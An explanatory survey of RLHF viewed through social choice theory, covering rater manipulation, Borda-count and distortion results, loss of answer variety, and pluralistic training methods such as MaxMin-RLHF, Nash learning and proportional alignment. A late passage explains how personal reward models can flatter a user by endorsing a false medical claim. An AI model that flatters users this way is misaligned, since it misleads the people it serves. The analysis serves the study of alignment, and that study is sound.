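Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how much damage raters could do by misreporting their preferences. In their model, each rater judges a fixed set of examples and may answer as though they had different preferences. They examined two existing methods for learning from people who disagree and found that neither was strategyproof, because raters could gain by misreporting. For one method, they constructed a case where a single rater who disagrees strongly with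 everyone else ruins the policy for the whole group by claiming to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule that nobody can manipulate, called strategyproof, must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to prove that a strategyproof method with k raters can, in the worst case, deliver no more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or one fortieth with 40 raters.

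One proposal fits a separate reward for each rater and combines the rewards by taking medians, so raters gain little by exaggerating their preferences. Under extra assumptions about which policies are possible, the incentive to lie shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. The method requires a record of who made each comparison, which most preference datasets lack.

Dai and Fleisig consider manipulation less pressing in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible answers and training produces scores rather than one winner. Unlike Blue's supporters, a contractor who sees a few answers to a stranger's question doesn't know all the options or how everyone else will vote.

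That makes precise tactics difficult, but a rater doesn't need them to mark down every answer with a certain political slant. The reward model will generalise from those judgments to answers the rater never saw. The size of the effect depends on the rater's share of the data, and a few workers produced most of Anthropic's early dataset. Users who rate a chatbot they rely on also have more of a stake in the outcome than paid raters do. Raters could influence the model in this way, but the theorems don't show how often anyone tries.

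### How far the voting analogy holds

In an election the candidates are fixed and every voter can rank all of them. An RLHF rater sees only a handful of the practically infinite possible answers, and the reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig conclude that some principles of voting theory don't carry over. For example, they see no clear way to apply the rule that the majority's favourite must win, since the aim is no longer to pick a winner. That is less true of a policy that strongly optimises the reward model than of the reward model itself, since the policy in the colour example came close to picking a winner at η = 5.

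The theorem also assumes that every answer can have its own score, whereas a real reward model has to score similar answers alike. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies such models, with rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features, and finds that they cannot always reproduce Borda count's ranking. They can even violate unanimity by ranking an answer below one that everybody likes less, which Borda count never does.

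Language models compute scores more flexibly. They turn each answer into a list of numbers, called its representation, and calculate the score from that list, so two answers with the same representation must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the representation therefore determines which answers count as separate candidates.

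One example is a cycle of three answers in which each beats the next with two-thirds of the vote. If the representation can't distinguish two of the answers, the reward model has to predict an even split between them, although people favour one by two to one. If it can distinguish all three, no set of scores matches the votes, because each win requires a score gap of log 2 and the gaps around a loop have to add up to zero.

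Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess error always consists of two parts, the information that the representation discards and the disagreement that no single scale can fit. A richer representation discards less information but tends to expose more cycles in the preferences. In their tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, a medium-sized representation often had the lowest total error.

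However, disagreement alone cannot explain that last finding. A scoring function need not use extra detail, so a richer representation never makes the best possible fit worse. In the three-answer cycle, the best scores are all equal with either representation, and the fit is equally poor. If larger representations did worse in the tests, another cause must be involved, such as a restricted scoring function or too little data.

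Real datasets also differ from the theorem in that most pairs of answers have only one rater. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that with exactly one recorded choice per pair, the reward model does rank the Condorcet winner first, if there is one. The paper offers this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice despite violating many principles of voting theory.

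But this is the Condorcet winner of the recorded choices, which may differ from the population's. If each pair of colours goes to one of the five people, chosen at random each time, red is certain to beat green. Blue, the favourite of three of the five, beats both of its rivals in only 36% of the possible datasets. Red beats both of its rivals in 40%, and the remaining 24% form cycles.

Most InstructGPT prompts had only one rater, so the recorded "majority" preference was a single contractor's. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts with different raters, which probably restores some of the averaging that the one-rater assumption removes. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the consistency "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of hiring more than one rater.

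Developers who have several raters per pair can restore majority rule by training only on the majority's choice for each pair. The reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Blue wins two, red wins one and green wins none. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already take majority votes, on the grounds that the minority's choices are noise.

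A step that looks like data cleaning can thus decide whether red or blue wins. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe this as a general pattern in which training details act as voting rules, whether or not the designers think of them that way. But taking the majority's choice makes a 51–49 split look unanimous, and it would not help the students who need the Pell Grant.

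Finally, the theorem is about rewards, but users interact with the policy, which also depends on the starting model. Borda count determines how much training multiplies each answer's starting probability, so the answer with the highest count may not end up the most common. With the colour scores above, if the starting model gives blue twice as often as red, blue stays ahead until η reaches about 2.3. Maura-Rivero and colleagues see little reassurance in this, because training less strongly towards the reward just leaves the model closer to a starting point that nobody voted for.

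Holliday and colleagues show that the starting model and the scoring formula can make the result differ greatly from ordinary Borda voting. DPO orders answers by Borda count if everyone ranks all of them and the starting model gives each the same probability. But even then, adding a person who ranks an answer first can make DPO give that answer less often, because the new ranking also helps the person's second choice. This never happens under a rule that turns Borda counts directly into probabilities. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that Borda count still violates key principles of voting theory when the KL penalty is added.

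## What the combined score costs users

RLHF is designed as if everyone shared one set of preferences and any differences were random error. When people really disagree, the reward model overrules some of them. That might be defensible if the trained model still served users well on average, but nothing in RLHF's design ensures this. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how far the average can fall below the best possible one.

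In their model, each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer. Users choose between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, each according to their own benefits but all with the same choice sharpness β. A method's distortion compares the best average benefit that any policy could give a population with the average benefit from the policy the method produces. It is the largest ratio of the first to the second in any population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means some population gets only half the average benefit it could have had.

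RLHF fits one set of scores to everyone's choices. Those scores describe what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", who may not resemble any real person. If 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, the mythical user mildly prefers A and picks B 40% of the time.

### Why choices hide the average

Inconsistent choices reveal a little about how much people care, as the Pell Grant example showed, but they reveal little more once people feel strongly enough to choose the same way almost every time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a case in which 70% of users gain 1 from an answer, compared with the alternative, and 30% lose more than 1. If β is 1 and the minority loses 3, the answer makes users worse off by 0.2 on average but wins 52.6% of comparisons. If the minority loses 100, users are worse off by 29.3 on average, and the answer still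 wins 51.2%. People who lose 3 already reject the answer 95% of the time, so a larger loss can hardly change their votes.

Aouad and colleagues also show, under simplifying assumptions, that the fitted reward is a weighted average of users' preferences that gives less weight to people who choose consistently. They conclude that training ignores the users who care most. That seems too strong, because in their formula the weight shrinks only in proportion to the strength of the preference, so a very determined user's influence levels off instead of vanishing.

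When benefits range from 0 to 1, the possible damage has a limit that depends on β. At β = 5, a difference in benefit of 0.01 raises the chance of choosing the better answer from 50% to about 51.25%. A difference of 1 is 100 times as large but raises the chance to 99.3%, an increase only about 40 times as large. Relative to its size, the smaller difference therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as the larger one.

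Gölz and colleagues show that every method faces a limit of this kind. Suppose that about 2.5% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. At β = 5, each answer in any pair is then chosen about half the time across all users. The special answer is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other, but the data don't show which answer it is. If there are many answers and each user makes only one comparison, a method can only guess, however many users take part.

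More generally, no method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is close to β/2 unless β is small, and about 2.5 at β = 5. The limit rises with β, so the guarantee is worse when raters are more reliable. If people rarely waver, their choices reveal little about how much they care. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might, 1% of the time, pick the worst possible answer over the best. That gives a β of about 4.6 and a limit of about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this limit exactly.

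One way to learn how much people care is to ask the same person to make the same comparison several times. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repetitions needed grows only in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit between any two options. Even small gaps therefore require few repetitions. But the proof assumes each answer is independent of the earlier ones, and a person who remembers their first choice will probably repeat it. Existing data also include few votes per person. The January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

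### How far RLHF can fall short

Without a KL penalty, RLHF always gives the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most the square of the limit above, or about 6.4 at β = 5. They also show that for large β the distortion is at least about β, twice what the best method can guarantee. The upper limit is a square because Borda count compares its winner and the best answer with all the answers rather than directly with each other, and the flattening of the logistic curve can distort both comparisons.

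Keeping the policy close to the starting model can make things much worse. Gölz and colleagues study a fixed limit on the KL divergence, and prove that a penalty leads to the same policies. Their argument uses three answers and two groups of users, and works with these numbers at β = 5:

| Answer | Benefit to 97.5% of users | Benefit to 2.5% of users | Average benefit | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
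| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 3.0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 3.1% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | – |

Suppose C appears in the comparisons a thousand times as often as A or B. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how they do against C, and B does slightly better. People prefer A to B in 71% of direct comparisons, but these are too rare to affect the scores much.

Without a KL limit this mistake would be harmless, because C has the highest score and is also the best answer. But suppose the starting model almost never gives C and splits its answers evenly between A and B. The KL limit then keeps the model from shifting to C but still lets it shift from A to B. After RLHF the model gives B nearly every time, and users get about an eighth of the benefit they would have had from A. At β = 10 a minority of 0.016% is enough, and the loss grows to a factor of about 600. RLHF's distortion, which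 measures this loss, grows exponentially in β.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. In InstructGPT's training, the two were similar. When the two sets of answers match exactly, Gölz and colleagues know that RLHF's distortion can reach about β, but not whether it can go higher. A mismatch is more likely when developers borrow a reward model trained on other models' answers, as Rufus-Air's developers did.

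These results also assume that the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently. If they are not, different answers can face different sets of opponents, and RLHF's distortion then has no upper limit at any β. LM Arena is a practical example because it fits the same kind of scores to its votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. In principle, its top model could be far less useful to people than a lower-ranked one.

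### Losses when nobody disagrees

Comparisons can mislead training even when all raters have the same preferences. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat questions as the voters. A model often cannot tell in advance which strategy will suit a question, so it has to use one strategy for many questions. Their example has three questions and three strategies, and these numbers fit it:

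| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

C is a compromise, nearly as good as the best option on every question, though never the best on any. RLHF still picks A, because C's narrow losses on the first two questions count as much as A's complete failure on the third. C loses here even under Borda count, which has a reputation for favouring compromises.

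Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem affects every method that learns only from comparisons, even with unlimited data and raters who never make mistakes. In the worst case, the ratio of the best achievable value to the value the method delivers grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Adding a small number of numerical ratings to the comparisons would keep that ratio below a constant.

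They suggest that backtracking, where a model stops to recheck or correct its own reasoning, is a compromise candidate in practice. It wastes effort on easy problems but helps solve some hard ones. They gave Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as a rater, two correct answers to each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

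This test shows how comparisons could discourage a useful habit, but both answers were always correct, so it left out cases where backtracking determines whether the answer is right. Human raters might also choose differently from Gemini. For maths, developers can avoid the problem by rewarding correct answers directly. That is much harder for tasks such as planning a trip, where a person has to judge the result.

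### From a split to a single answer

A reward model can capture a split in people's preferences perfectly and still lead to a policy that hardly reflects it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive this effect for two answers in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p of people prefer A, the best policy's odds of giving A are the starting model's odds multiplied by (p/(1−p))^η. For a 60–40 split and a starting model with even odds, the policy's odds are 1.5^η, so at η = 5 it gives A 88% of the time, as calculated earlier. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically give the KL penalty a weight between 0.01 and 0.1, which means an η between 10 and 100.

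| People who prefer A | η = 1 | η = 5 | η = 10 | η = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

This narrowing is a separate problem from distortion, and it doesn't necessarily lower the average benefit. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and everyone gains 1 from the answer they prefer and nothing from the other. Always giving A yields an average of 0.6, while giving A 60% of the time yields only 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If the model can't tell users apart, always giving A maximizes the average benefit.

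Variety matters for other reasons. A user who asks how to reduce inequality may want to hear the range of views people hold, and a novelist who asks for ten ideas wants ten different ones. Slocum and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, with DPO, which has the same optimal policy as RLHF. When they asked it for stories about a doctor, it often reused the same name for the main character.

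When models had up to 128 attempts at hard grade-school maths problems, a training method that explicitly rewarded variety did 10% better than DPO because it tried more approaches. DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

Slocum and colleagues blame the loss of variety on the KL penalty, because a single weight controls both how close the policy stays to the starting model and how varied its answers are. A developer who weakens the penalty to let the model improve also loses variety. But narrowing the range of answers can be useful when people disagree only because some of them made mistakes, since favouring the majority's choice may correct many of those mistakes.

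The trained model doesn't always favor what the majority prefers, either. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually disregards minority preferences, and traces it partly to the starting model. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, but the starting model gives B 90% of the time. At η = 1, the best policy gives A only 14% of the time.

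Such lopsided starting points appear to be common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, the starting model usually assigned one answer a far higher probability than the other. They suspect that answer length is part of the reason, since each extra word lowers the probability of that exact answer. The reward models' preferences were much less extreme.

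One measure of the effect is the KL divergence between the trained policy's and the reward model's preference probabilities for two answers. At η = 1, the divergence under standard RLHF was 2.23 with Llama-2-7B and 1.16 with OPT-1.3B. A modified penalty that rewards variety reduced these to 1.57 and 0.68, so more than half the mismatch remained in each case. The measure compares each policy only with the reward model, so it doesn't show how well either policy matches what people want.

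### How large the losses are in practice

A worst-case distortion of 2.5 means that the comparisons alone cannot rule out users getting only 40% of the benefit they could have had, not that this is typical. The figure also depends on what counts as zero benefit. In the example with the special answer, adding 1 to every benefit would leave everyone's choices unchanged but shrink the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.015. The bounds are therefore most informative for comparing methods and don't show how much benefit users lose with a deployed assistant. To measure that, a researcher would have to find out how much people value answers they never received.

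Aouad and colleagues provide one estimate for a more typical population. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 real people, based on each person's answers to a long survey, and to estimate how likely each person was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's data. A reward model fitted in the usual way ranked 12–13% of pairs differently from the simulated population's average preference. Changing the loss function reduced this to about 8%, so the standard way of combining people's choices caused a noticeable share of the errors. But most of the misranked pairs may be nearly tied, in which case users would lose little.

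The average result can also be good while the result for one group is poor. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that even Nash learning's guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to the groups within it.

The clearest measurements of how much minorities lose come from simulated raters. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and varied the size of each group in the training data. When the groups were equal, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. That fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the larger group rose from 67% to 72%.

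Chakraborty and colleagues then used such reward models to train Tulu2-7B, another small open model, and had GPT-4 judge the results from each group's point of view, for three pairs of groups. After training on ten-to-one data, the smaller group preferred the new model's answers to the original model's only 45–46% of the time, compared with 52–54% after training on equal groups. The larger group preferred the new model 54–56% of the time. By this measure, RLHF on the ten-to-one data left the minority slightly worse off than no RLHF. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern was the same for all three pairs.

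*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in another controlled experiment. With one averaged reward, the best-served group was 15.9 percentage points ahead of the worst-served group. Learning the groups' preferences separately cut the gap to 9.6 points.

Both experiments deliberately gave the groups different preferences, so they show that a single reward can fail a minority, but not how often real minorities differ so sharply from everyone else. Elle's comparison of seven reward models with real survey answers gives some indication. The models largely agreed on which income groups and political parties they matched best, with average correlations between their rankings of 0.91 for income and 0.83 for party. The average for ethnicity was only 0.3, so the ethnic groups matched worst varied much more from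 model to model. These figures are based on how well rewards match opinions, and a group whose opinions a model matches poorly may still find its answers useful.

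## Training methods that preserve disagreement

A model could reasonably handle disagreement among people in several ways, and a training method that suits one may be useless for another. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three. Suppose many users ask whether it is wrong to eat meat. The model could set out several reasonable views in one answer (Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of views a society finds acceptable). It could answer from a view the user has chosen, such as a Buddhist or a utilitarian one (steerable pluralism). Or it could give each view as often as people in a given population hold it, so if 30% of them think eating meat is wrong, the model says so in 30% of its answers (distributional pluralism).

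A researcher simulating a survey needs the population's distribution of answers, but someone deciding what to cook for a guest gains nothing from an answer drawn at random. Several views, or one that fits the guest, would be more useful.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their Borda count theorem, uses the same anonymous comparisons as RLHF. But its reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats an answer's score on any occasion as a random draw from the normal distribution they define. The chance of preferring answer A to answer B is then:

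P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 much like the logistic function. Another version gives each answer a probability for every score on a fixed list, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate.

Suppose A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The formula predicts that A wins 74% of comparisons. A cautious developer might instead rank answers by a score near the bottom of their range, such as the 1st percentile. A scores about −1.5 there and B about 0.3, so B ranks higher.

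Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributional reward models on Anthropic's mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, where an ordinary reward model had scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the jailbreaks. When answers were ranked by average score, the distributional models did worse, at 30.5% for the normal-distribution version and 32.1% for the list version. Ranking by the 1st percentile of the predicted scores cut these figures to 20.3% and 13.4%. Ranked this way, the list version still predicted which answers people found helpful 66.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from ranking by the low end of the predicted scores, which was possible because the models predicted a spread. Like the earlier jailbreak results, these figures are for reward models only.

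The spread can also help developers notice that a dataset mixes conflicting standards, even if nobody recorded which standard each rater used. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers, with the rest coming from hidden context. In the normal version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

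The drawback of caution is that it penalises every answer that divides people. A paragraph about the Pell Grant also divides users, and a cautious chatbot might drop it for the same reason that it drops instructions for a crime. The method also treats the two scores in a comparison as independent draws, so its output doesn't show whether the people who dislike one answer are the same people who like another.

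### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* tries to group raters who have similar preferences. It requires knowing which comparisons came from the same rater, but not the rater's identity. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model on its raters' comparisons, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Training then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy to raise that reward.

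In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them short. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. But the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment, so a short, positive review could satisfy both groups.

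The larger test used Tulu2-7B and the GPT-4-simulated groups described earlier. The algorithm sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds. Across the three pairs of groups, every group preferred MaxMin-RLHF's answers to the original model's 54.5–60% of the time. With ordinary RLHF, the minority preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 45–46% of the time when the majority outnumbered it ten to one in training. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over ordinary RLHF trained on equal groups was much smaller, between 1 and 8 percentage points, so much of the benefit could come from balancing the data.

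A more basic difficulty is deciding which group is worst off. Only the differences between reward scores are meaningful, so comparisons cannot put two groups on a common scale, and the developer has to choose the scale. The objective also protects a tiny group as much as a huge one, which is attractive if the group is poor students but less so if it is a few people with extreme tastes.

### Finding a policy that no other policy beats

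Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, dropped the single score altogether. They train a preference model that reads a prompt and two answers and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. Because it judges pairs, it can represent a cycle, and its predictions don't depend on how often each answer appeared in the data. Training then looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

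max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This is a game between two players with the same options. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. In practice, the policy writes one answer and an opponent that blends the policy with the starting model writes another. The preference model compares the two answers, and its output is the reward.

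Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the solution is the maximal lottery, the voting rule they had recommended, provided that indifferent people choose at random. A maximal lottery picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and chooses at random among the options in a cycle if there isn't. The researchers tested this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of red, green and blue. With the preferences of the five people from the earlier example, RLHF produced red nearly every time and a method from the Nash family produced blue nearly every time. When they removed green, both methods produced blue. With the cyclic preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla, the Nash method produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green.

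Munos and colleagues also compared the methods on summarising text. PaLM 2, a large Google model, judged their best version's summaries better than an RLHF model's about 60% of the time. They caution that this does not show that Nash learning is better, because the two methods used different learned models of preference, which may have differed in quality.

They argue that the Nash solution suits a diverse population better, and give an example in which three types of people lead to an almost even mix of three answers. But the mix arises because the preferences in that example form a cycle. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that when 51% of people prefer A to B, Nash learning gives A every time, just as RLHF does without a KL penalty. Nash learning keeps accidents of the data from overriding the majority, but it does little for the other 49%.

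Nash learning's advantage in average benefit may also be smaller than the earlier distortion results suggested. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* reports a 2026 proof by Oko and colleagues that RLHF with capped rewards has distortion of the same order as Nash learning's if both answers in each comparison come independently from the starting model.

### Giving each answer its share

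Kim and colleagues wanted a policy that gives each answer about as often as people rank it first. Their method, population-proportional alignment, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, needs no information about raters. Comparisons don't record first choices, but they do limit them. Everyone whose favourite is blue votes for blue in every comparison, so the share of such people cannot exceed blue's lowest vote share against any rival. Call that lowest share u. The policy gives each answer in proportion to it:

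π(answer i) = u_i / (sum of u over all answers)

In the colour example, red's lowest share is 40%, against blue. Blue's lowest share is 60%, against both red and green. Green's is zero, because everyone prefers red to green. The policy therefore gives red 40% of the time and blue 60%, which are the shares of people who rank them first.

The table compares the methods on this example, without a KL penalty. It assumes that people gain 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and nothing from their third.

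| Method | Red | Blue | Benefit to red's 2 supporters | Benefit to blue's 3 supporters | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Nash learning | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 67% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Proportional | 40% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

None of the methods ever gives green. RLHF has the best average here because the assumed benefits are evenly spaced, and Borda count and average benefit agree in that case. MaxMin-RLHF's result also depends on that assumption. If blue's supporters valued red at 0.9 instead of 0.5, MaxMin-RLHF would give red 91% of the time, even with the same votes.

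The limits on first choices aren't always this exact. Suppose all three pairs of colours split evenly. Half the people might rank red, green, blue and the other half the reverse, so green is nobody's favourite. Or half might rank red, blue, green and the other half the reverse, so blue is nobody's favourite. The votes are the same in both cases, so the proportional method must treat them the same way, and it gives each colour a third of the time. The two colours that people rank first then get two-thirds of their fair share, and the method still gives the third colour, which nobody ranks first. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M possible answers, no method using only comparisons can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its fair share.

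A test of the proportional method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The method gave every film at least 49% of its fair share, while RLHF and Nash learning gave some films nothing. But a viewer who gets one recommendation from the proportional method usually gets somebody else's favourite, and people preferred its picks to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's.

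The evidence from language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on preferences simulated by GPT-4.1. When the simulated raters differed over writing style, the worst-served group's fraction of its fair share rose from 0.38 under DPO to 0.50. When they differed over the level of expertise they wanted, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. The overall win rate fell by less than one point in both cases. In a test with ten colours, the fraction rose from zero to 0.09, while the win rate fell from 86% to 62%.

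Proportional training also reduces how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences. In the film test, a group that lied raised the probability of its favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. Under a version of proportional training that slightly favours popular films, the gain was less than 0.1 points. The worst-case guarantee is much weaker, since a group with 20% of the population could still raise its favourite's probability to 60%.

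Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can be even roughly proportional and also always pick an option that beats all others head to head. The two goals conflict in the colour example, because picking blue every time leaves red's supporters with nothing. They include a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's choice, but someone has to choose its value.

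### Keeping several reward models

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use a small set of weighted reward models. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer that answer. In the colour example, a set of two models is perfectly calibrated if one ranks red first, then green, then blue, with a weight of 40%, and the other ranks blue first, then red, then green, with a weight of 60%.

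The developer would then train a separate policy for each reward model and could serve any of the three aims. A chatbot could show answers from all the policies, use the one closest to a user's stated view, or pick one at random according to its weight. In the colour example, picking at random gives the same 40–60 split as the proportional method.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set can be computationally intractable, even with one prompt and exact vote shares. Halpern and colleagues therefore build an approximate one by fitting a reward model to the vote shares, fitting the next to the remaining error, adjusting all the weights, and repeating. They prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error the developer will accept.

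Halpern and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Sets of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always assigns the whole vote to one answer, and the gains levelled off at about six models. This is a weak comparison, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split. A stronger test would check whether policies trained on the separate rewards preserve that split. They came closest to this when they had each reward model rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings often differed.

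The method doesn't need to know who the raters are, but it needs several for each pair, and most preference data have only one. As with the evenly split colours, several different sets of reward models can match the same votes, so a model in the set may not match any real group of people. A set that matches the population will also include its extremes. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree sharply with most people without losing much calibration, but the developer must again decide which views are too extreme.

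### Different answers for different groups

All the policies in the table give everyone the same mix of colours. If its input identified the user, the chatbot could give everyone their first choice, red for red's supporters and blue for blue's.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* (October 2026) extends Nash learning in this direction. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap, so one person might be a parent, a coffee expert and a remote worker. The method keeps one mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of the mixes for their groups. Each comparison updates the mixes of all the rater's groups. A separate policy for every combination of groups would spread the data too thinly, since ten groups can produce about a thousand combinations.

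With enough data, no fixed policy is much more popular within any named group than what its members already receive. Each group therefore gets the same limit on distortion that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. For a group whose members share a favourite answer, the loss shrinks towards zero. The amount of data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but small groups require more comparisons overall because fewer raters belong to them.

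The paper's main test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison from each person in training. Under the new method, the worst-served group could have gained 8% more benefit from the best single policy for that group. This gap was 28% under Nash learning but only 12% when the coffees were served at random, so for the worst-served group, Nash learning was worse than no training at all. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of people rating six answers to why the sky is blue. The gap was 7% for the new method and 36% for Nash learning.

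The tests used four coffees and six fixed answers, whereas a chatbot can write anything. The guarantee also covers only the groups that someone has named, so a developer might name age groups and miss a religious minority. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings. Halpern and colleagues add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. The chatbot also has to know a user's groups when it answers. For groups based on income, religion or health, this means collecting information that many people would rather not give.

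### One reward model per person

Personal reward models learn from each user's own choices, so they don't need predefined groups. Few people make enough comparisons to train a model from scratch, so these methods also use other people's comparisons. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar et al., 2024) trains a network that turns a few of a user's past choices into a list of numbers, which a shared reward model takes as input along with the answer. Other methods sort users into clusters or predict a new group's preferences from a few examples.

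A few choices are weak evidence of what a person prefers. Someone who doesn't care about length has about a 17% chance of picking the shorter answer in at least seven of ten comparisons. A system given those ten choices may then write tersely for that person, who has no such preference. With data as sparse as LM Arena's, it is hard to learn much about anyone without assuming that they resemble other people.

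More data would worsen a different problem, which is that personal reward models can favor flattery. Suppose 30% of users believe a false claim about a medicine. A shared reward model learns that the correct answer wins 70% of comparisons. A personal model for one of the believers learns that the false answer wins, because its only evidence is that user's approval. Shared training handles disagreement badly, but in this case other users' disagreement protects the believer from flattery.

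Halpern and colleagues cite the danger of echo chambers as a reason to keep a small set of reward models instead of one per user. Another option is to limit what the system may personalise. A user's choices could reasonably determine an answer's length, tone or religious perspective, but not whether the answer calls a drug interaction dangerous. Developers would have to separate these two kinds of feature during training, because a click on the preferred answer doesn't show which feature the user liked.

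### Asking the public for principles

Developers can also ask people what rules a chatbot should follow and train it on those rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with about 1,000 Americans chosen to resemble the adult population. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution.

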